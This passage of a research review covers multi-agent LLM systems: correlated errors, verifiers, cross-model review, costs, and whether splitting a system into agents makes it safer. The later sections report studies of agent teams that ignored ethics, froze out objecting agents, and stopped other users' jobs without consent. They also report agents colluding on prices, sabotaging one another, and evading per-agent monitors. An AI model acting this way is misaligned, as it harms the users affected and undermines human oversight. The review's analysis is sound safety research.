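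The equation as a whole is also of limited use for prediction. On data held out from the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success ($R^2=0.373$), compared with 51.3% in the earlier version of the study, which had four benchmarks. A much simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%. The full equation identified the best design in 87% of held-out cases from familiar benchmarks. For the three newer models, however, it always predicted that the hybrid design would be best, and another design always did better.

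### How agents come to share a mistake

*PACE* shows more directly how a mistake can spread. Five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. Their final accuracy was 56.7%, about the same as a vote among independent answers. But all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with only 2.4% when they answered independently. If a company had a person check only the cases where its agents disagreed, nearly seven times as many errors would go unchecked after a debate as with independent answers.

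A second test gave each of the five agents different evidence. They all saw four clues that favoured a wrong answer, and each also saw two of six private clues that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The debating team was right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. All five agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of cases.

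Agreement then made agents less likely to correct the mistake. When the other four agents all gave the same wrong answer as an agent, it abandoned that answer only 4.4% of the time. When the researcher replaced their messages with messages about other questions, the agent abandoned its answer 63% of the time. Larger models may share evidence better, but the test shows why a team can have all the facts it needs and still get the answer wrong. For the company's assistant to answer correctly, the one agent that read the decisive clause has to mention it, and the others have to give it more weight than their own agreement.

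*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a similar cause for teams that solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Later agents tend to accept and build on earlier agents' framing of the problem. The paper therefore recommends instructing checkers to look for faults instead of cooperating with the agents they check.

### What a verifier adds

As the five-stage pipeline showed, a verifier catches fewer errors if it makes mistakes for the same reasons as the agent it checks. Anchan and Sen call the share it still catches its effective recall, $q_{\text{eff}}=q(1-\rho_{gv})$. If a verifier would catch 90% of a contract reader's wrong dates when the two share no causes of error ($q$), but in 40% of cases misreads dates for the same reason as the reader ($\rho_{gv}$), it catches $0.9\times0.6=54\%$ of them.

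Catching an error isn't enough if the second attempt repeats it. If a step fails with probability $e$, and a retry after a caught failure fails with probability $e_r$, the step still fails with probability

$$e(1-q_{\text{eff}})+e\,q_{\text{eff}}\,e_r$$

Suppose the contract reader gets 10% of dates wrong. With the verifier above and a retry that fails 10% of the time, the error rate falls to 5.1%. If the reader makes the same mistake on half of its retries, the rate falls only to 7.3%. If it always makes the same mistake, the rate stays at 10%, and the verifier is useful only if it can pass the contract to a person or a different reader.

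A verifier can also make discussion between agents safer. In the earlier example, messages corrected 20% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones. If a verifier lets through nine tenths of the helpful changes and one tenth of the harmful ones, these shares become 18% and 1%. Discussion then helps until the agents' initial accuracy reaches 95%, rather than 67%. This requires a verifier that can tell good changes from bad ones, such as a program's tests, rather than one that just agrees with the majority.

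The same verifier is worth more to some agents than to others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, consider a model that keeps trying until a verifier accepts its answer. If the model is right with probability $a$, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the accepted answers are right with probability

$$\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}$$

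They call the increase over $a$ the verifier gain. For a contract reader that is right 80% of the time, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 88%. If the verifier accepts only 20% of wrong answers, accuracy rises to 95%. The formula assumes unlimited attempts and at least some chance of a right answer, so it does not apply to a date that the reader always misreads.

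### A fresh context or a different model

The easiest verifier to add is the same model checking its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models correct a mistake in their own output as readily as the same mistake in text from someone else. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted more corrections, so the models had the ability but often didn't use it. The study tested open models without extended reasoning, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

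This suggests that a model would check its own work better in a new session, where the work looks like somebody else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed this and reported an improvement, but its author later reanalysed the data and found a much smaller effect. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Reviewers were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its comments that matched a planted error.

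| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |
| Claude in a new session | 28.6% |
| Claude in the original session | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% |
| Claude reviewing a second time in the original session | 21.7% |

Only the repeated review differed significantly from the review in a new session. The comparison also changed two things at once, because Claude could not see the original request in the new session. Anchan and Sen hypothesize that a verifier with a fresh context shares fewer causes of error with the agent it checks, but they say this is untested. A controlled test would give the same verifier the same instructions and outputs, once inside the original context and once outside it. Cognition's experience with a second copy of Devin reviewing code is encouraging, but it doesn't include this comparison either.

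Song found a larger difference when combining two reviews. Two new-session reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair would have found about 64% if the two models had missed errors independently, so they still missed more of the same errors than chance would predict. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of a slightly smaller set, which isn't significantly worse than the mixed pair. The gain may therefore come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not just a different one.

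The best reviewer also varied with the material. Claude in a new session scored higher than GPT-5.4 on program code (40.7% against 37.2%) but lower on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the data have other weaknesses. A program matched comments to planted errors, all the material was in Korean, and most of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered Claude's scores. Song also excluded one set of self-reviews because it might not have been genuine model output.

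Lu and colleagues provide broader evidence for using a different model to check answers. They tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. The verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. The gain was also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or others in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

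Part of that pattern may arise simply because a strong model has fewer errors to find in its own work than in a weaker model's. The verifier that raised accuracy from 80% to 88% would raise it from 50% to 66%, a gain of nearly 16 points instead of 8, without checking any better. Newer models may also gain little from checking their own answers because they already do so while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

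For a second check of the company's contracts, a capable model from another developer is therefore better than another copy of the first model, though the evidence is stronger for short test questions than for real documents. A weak outside model isn't a good substitute, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower as a reviewer than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work.

### Larger teams and what they cost

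Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one to nine agents, using two Gemini models on one benchmark. With the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance was best with seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team did best with fewer than seven, and the centralised team gained little from having more than five agents.

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents because each agent has more colleagues to answer. For a team of $n$ agents, Kim and colleagues estimate it as

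$$2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The ten-agent figure lies beyond the sizes they tested, and the formula does not account for large differences between designs. With three agents, for example, the independent team averaged 11 turns and the decentralised team 26. Under a fixed budget, longer discussions leave each agent less of the budget for reasoning.

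Adding agents also increases token use. For the same number of tokens, the single agent achieved about three times as many successes as the centralised team and five times as many as the hybrid one. Kim and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system, in which a team of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In the debate experiment in *PACE*, a vote on the first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

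Replacing some agents with cheaper models can lower accuracy. In centralised teams on the web-research benchmark, mixtures of models scored an average of 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model. Using the weaker model as the orchestrator was slightly better than using it for the workers. With GPT-5 and its smallest version, the first arrangement scored 21% and the second scored 19%. Decentralised mixtures scored about 2 points above teams that used only the stronger model, a difference too small to mean much.

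Even a team of two can do worse than one agent, as Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports for a pair of coding models. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) examines whether current training prepares models for flexible collaboration. Meyerson and colleagues' system for a million-step puzzle used far more model calls than any of these teams, but it avoided the overhead of discussion because it chose answers by vote, without messages between calls.

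## Whether dividing a system makes its conduct safer

An agent can do harm while completing its task. For example, an assistant asked to collect the small company's overdue invoices could collect them all by threatening customers. Some researchers think dividing a system makes such conduct less likely, because no single component has enough scope to pursue a harmful aim. Experiments with teams of language models have given this idea little support so far, although those teams differ in important ways from the systems its advocates had in mind.

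### Services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers an alternative to picturing advanced AI as one extremely capable agent with long-term goals. Such an agent might seek resources and resist changes to itself, since both would help it achieve almost any goal. Drexler instead proposes a large pool of services, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). One service translates, another designs, a third criticises designs, and others develop new services, so the pool could do anything a general agent could. However capable a translation service is, its only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, so it would have no use for extra resources.

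Drexler argued that such a pool need not behave like one agent with its own aims. There is no standard way to add up the goals of several agents, and agents that compete or attack one another's proposals aren't pursuing a shared goal. A person who distrusts one service can also ask a competing service the same question.

He also expected division to make systems easier to control, even if nobody understands the networks inside them. Developers can test each component by itself, have separate reviewers check its work, and limit the information it receives, which limits what it can pass on.

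Reviewers are useful only if they don't collude with the system they review. According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar agents that deal with one another repeatedly and can see one another's actions. It gets harder when there are more agents and when their histories, information and roles differ, especially if a single critic can expose a deception.

This shows that designers could arrange services safely, but not that they will. Drexler himself warned that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

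Drexler's prediction that developers would strip out abilities a task doesn't need has also aged badly. He expected, for example, that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, objects that he neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The model that translates the company's letters can now usually plan its deliveries too. Drexler allowed that a service could have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job, and his restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, extends the idea to large language models. But if every service runs on the same general model, only a service's instructions, permissions and information limit it to a narrow job.

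### Pressure towards autonomous agents

The writer Gwern gives an economic reason to doubt that AI will stay in the form of bounded services. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticises a related proposal, that an AI should only recommend actions and leave people to approve and carry them out. Human checking limits how fast such a system can work. If checking takes a share $h$ of the total time, and better software makes everything else $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

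$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

If a person's checks take up half the time a process needs, faster software can at most double the speed of the process. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the software improves.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because choosing which data to study or which experiment to run is itself a kind of action. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the economic argument, saying that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense.

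These arguments are stronger against human approval than against division, since a team of specialised agents can run without a person just as a single agent can. But the same pressure does threaten separate reviewers because each one adds time and cost. A company in a hurry would probably keep the divisions in its system that speed up the work and drop those that only make it safer.

### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

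Another objection is that components can do harm together even if each behaves acceptably. Suppose one component of the company's assistant lists customers who owe money, another writes the reminder most likely to get the company paid quickly, and a third sends it whenever an invoice is still unpaid. If no component counts the reminders, the three together could harass a customer who is in hospital.

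Anderson (2026) restates this objection in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, after several incidents in which groups of agents acted harmfully. He argues that a group often lacks the safety properties of its members. For example, he cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that every agent in a group can be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction by people, without the group being corrigible.

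Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents in simulated consulting work. They wrote ten requests for business proposals, based on cases in which American regulators had alleged unlawful conduct. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that scored higher on business goals but lower on ethics than a single agent's. When human raters scored the proposals from 0 to 1, the single agent's averaged 0.72 for ethics and the teams' averaged 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but about 78% of the gap in the automated ethics scores remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

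The agents' messages suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, and other agents stopped emailing those that objected. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in consultancy but remained when the task was recommending news articles. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

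### Why teams acted less safely

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using two of the same tasks. In one, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which in this task is fatal if missed. Treating a patient costs \$4,000 and discharging one costs \$500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below \$1,000.

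No program could both stay within the budget and treat 95% of the patients with sepsis, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The budget covered treatment for at most 14 patients, half the number with sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating 27, which brought the average cost to at least \$1,445. The other task was to recommend 50 news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

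Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The table shows how much safer the results were than an ordinary team's, as the percentage-point difference in the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The "improved team" had two additions, described below.

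| Model | Sepsis: one agent | Sepsis: improved team | News: one agent | News: improved team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +84.2 | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +29.0 | +16.6 | +15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +36.1 | +12.0 | +4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +19.1 | +13.8 | +11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +10.9 | +14.6 | +10.4 |

A gain of 84.2 points means that ordinary teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught at most 16% of cases on average. But the same model had the smallest gap on the news task. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or its results on another task.

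A higher safety score isn't always a better result. A program that treats everyone catches every case, but it costs \$4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, reasoning that it shows what an aligned agent with full information would choose.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, social psychologists' term for when people in a group fail to act because each leaves it to the others. A programmer who writes one module may never run the whole program on real patients, or may see it miss sepsis cases and treat the problem as somebody else's job. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the whole program, saw harmful results, and tried to fix them. Ordinary teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than the single agent, even though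 any of their nine members could have run the test.

The researchers then estimated how much of the safety gap these behaviours explained. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24.1 points. It fell to 18.4 after they controlled for testing, to 16.8 after they also controlled for seeing harm, and to 3.9 after they also controlled for attempts to fix it. The three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but only 16% on the news task, which was not statistically significant.

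The 84% is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks. The researchers assigned the team designs at random but only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program, so something else could have affected both this behaviour and the results. The model that read the records was also given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced what it looked for, even though its instructions required a quotation for every judgement.

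### What made the teams safer

The most reliable remedy combined the improved team's two additions. The manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams into or close to the range between single agents with an extra safety instruction and those without one. On the news task, it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

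The safety lead and the document seem to work differently. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the average score by 26.4 points, and about three quarters of this gain came with more testing, noticing and fixing. The document alone added 15.2 points with almost no change in those behaviours, so it probably made each programmer's decisions more cautious. On the news task, the lead alone added only 1.5 points.

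Several of the more obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and reviews by the manager, each with ordinary and safety-focused instructions. They also tried telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system and requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The failure of the reviews is evidence against relying on separate critics that are copies of the model they review. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's proposal, which called for critics with different histories, information and roles.

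### One agent for each person

Members of a team usually share a goal, but agents that work for different people may not. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with a team that had one agent per person, using 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers wanted their fixes added to a shared program before a deadline. In a third, a clinic with a full calendar had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced.

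The table gives results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could send messages. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible, and the last two show the share of urgent cases that the clinic handled successfully.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
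| Shared program | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol showed a larger gap in the clinic when the facts arrived over several calls, with 92.6% for one agent and 56.9% for the team. In the budget setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause, but the pattern resembles diffusion of responsibility.

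A high group score can also hide bad conduct. In the budget setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

The remedies depended on the setting. In the budget setting, small teams did better than the single agent when they had an extra agent told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent scored 84.3% without the new instructions, so this isn't a fair test of the two designs.

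In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user's special request sometimes reached the ordering agent too late. The request was sent to that agent in 94–99% of completed team runs, but it was in the agent's context at the time of the order in only 47–67%. In plain reruns of the Opus 5 cases that had failed, the agents honoured the request 45.5% of the time. Giving one lead agent sole control of the checkout hardly changed this rate, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

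### Inspection and accountability

Dividing a system gives an inspector more to read, because the agents have to write down what they pass to one another. Srinivasan and colleagues had a separate record from each agent, so they could look for the stage at which a team had failed. A single agent also leaves a record in its tool calls and written reasoning, but its internal activity is much harder to interpret than a message.

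The messages may not reveal the problem, however, because each one can look reasonable when the failure is an omission, such as nobody testing the whole program. Similarly, Anderson points out that automated monitoring can miss a harm spread across several agents if it examines each agent separately. Agents can also coordinate without messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which each agent sought the highest profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, but even with no direct channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The game had several of the features that Drexler said make collusion easy, including few participants, repeated rounds and visible actions.

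A divided system also has to combine the information its agents hold. In another Anthropic test, each agent in a group of four had only some of the facts needed to choose between two options. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An inspector who reads only one agent's messages also lacks some of the facts.

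The safety lead makes one agent accountable for the result, but to do the job, it needs to see the whole system and be able to change any part of it. The company would then lose some of the protection that Drexler expected from limited information and permissions, and a fault in the lead could affect the whole system. One compromise, which these experiments didn't test, is to let the lead read everything and stop actions, but not make payments or bookings itself.

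Appointing a lead is harder when the agents belong to different organisations, as when the company's assistant deals with an airline's. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for such deployments, which they prepared for the Australian government.

### Copies with the same dispositions

If all the components use one base model, they probably share its tendencies as well as its mistakes. A model that has become broadly misaligned after narrow training could be misaligned in every role. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choices even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to their working copy of a program.

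Copies of a model share its dispositions, so they are likely to overlook the same harmful plan, which weakens the case for using them as reviewers. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model as a monitor, ideally one from another family.

Copies of the same model can still behave differently in different roles. Srinivasan and colleagues used identical weights for the single agent and the team, yet the single agent was more likely to check for harm. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions about which programming language to use for the same software. The copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another's work, although 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

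Training agents to work together could reduce such conflicts, but it could also make reviewers less independent. Epoch AI expects this kind of training to become common. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to take orders from an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents in one of the recent incidents. A reviewer with that habit might approve work that it would have questioned on its own.
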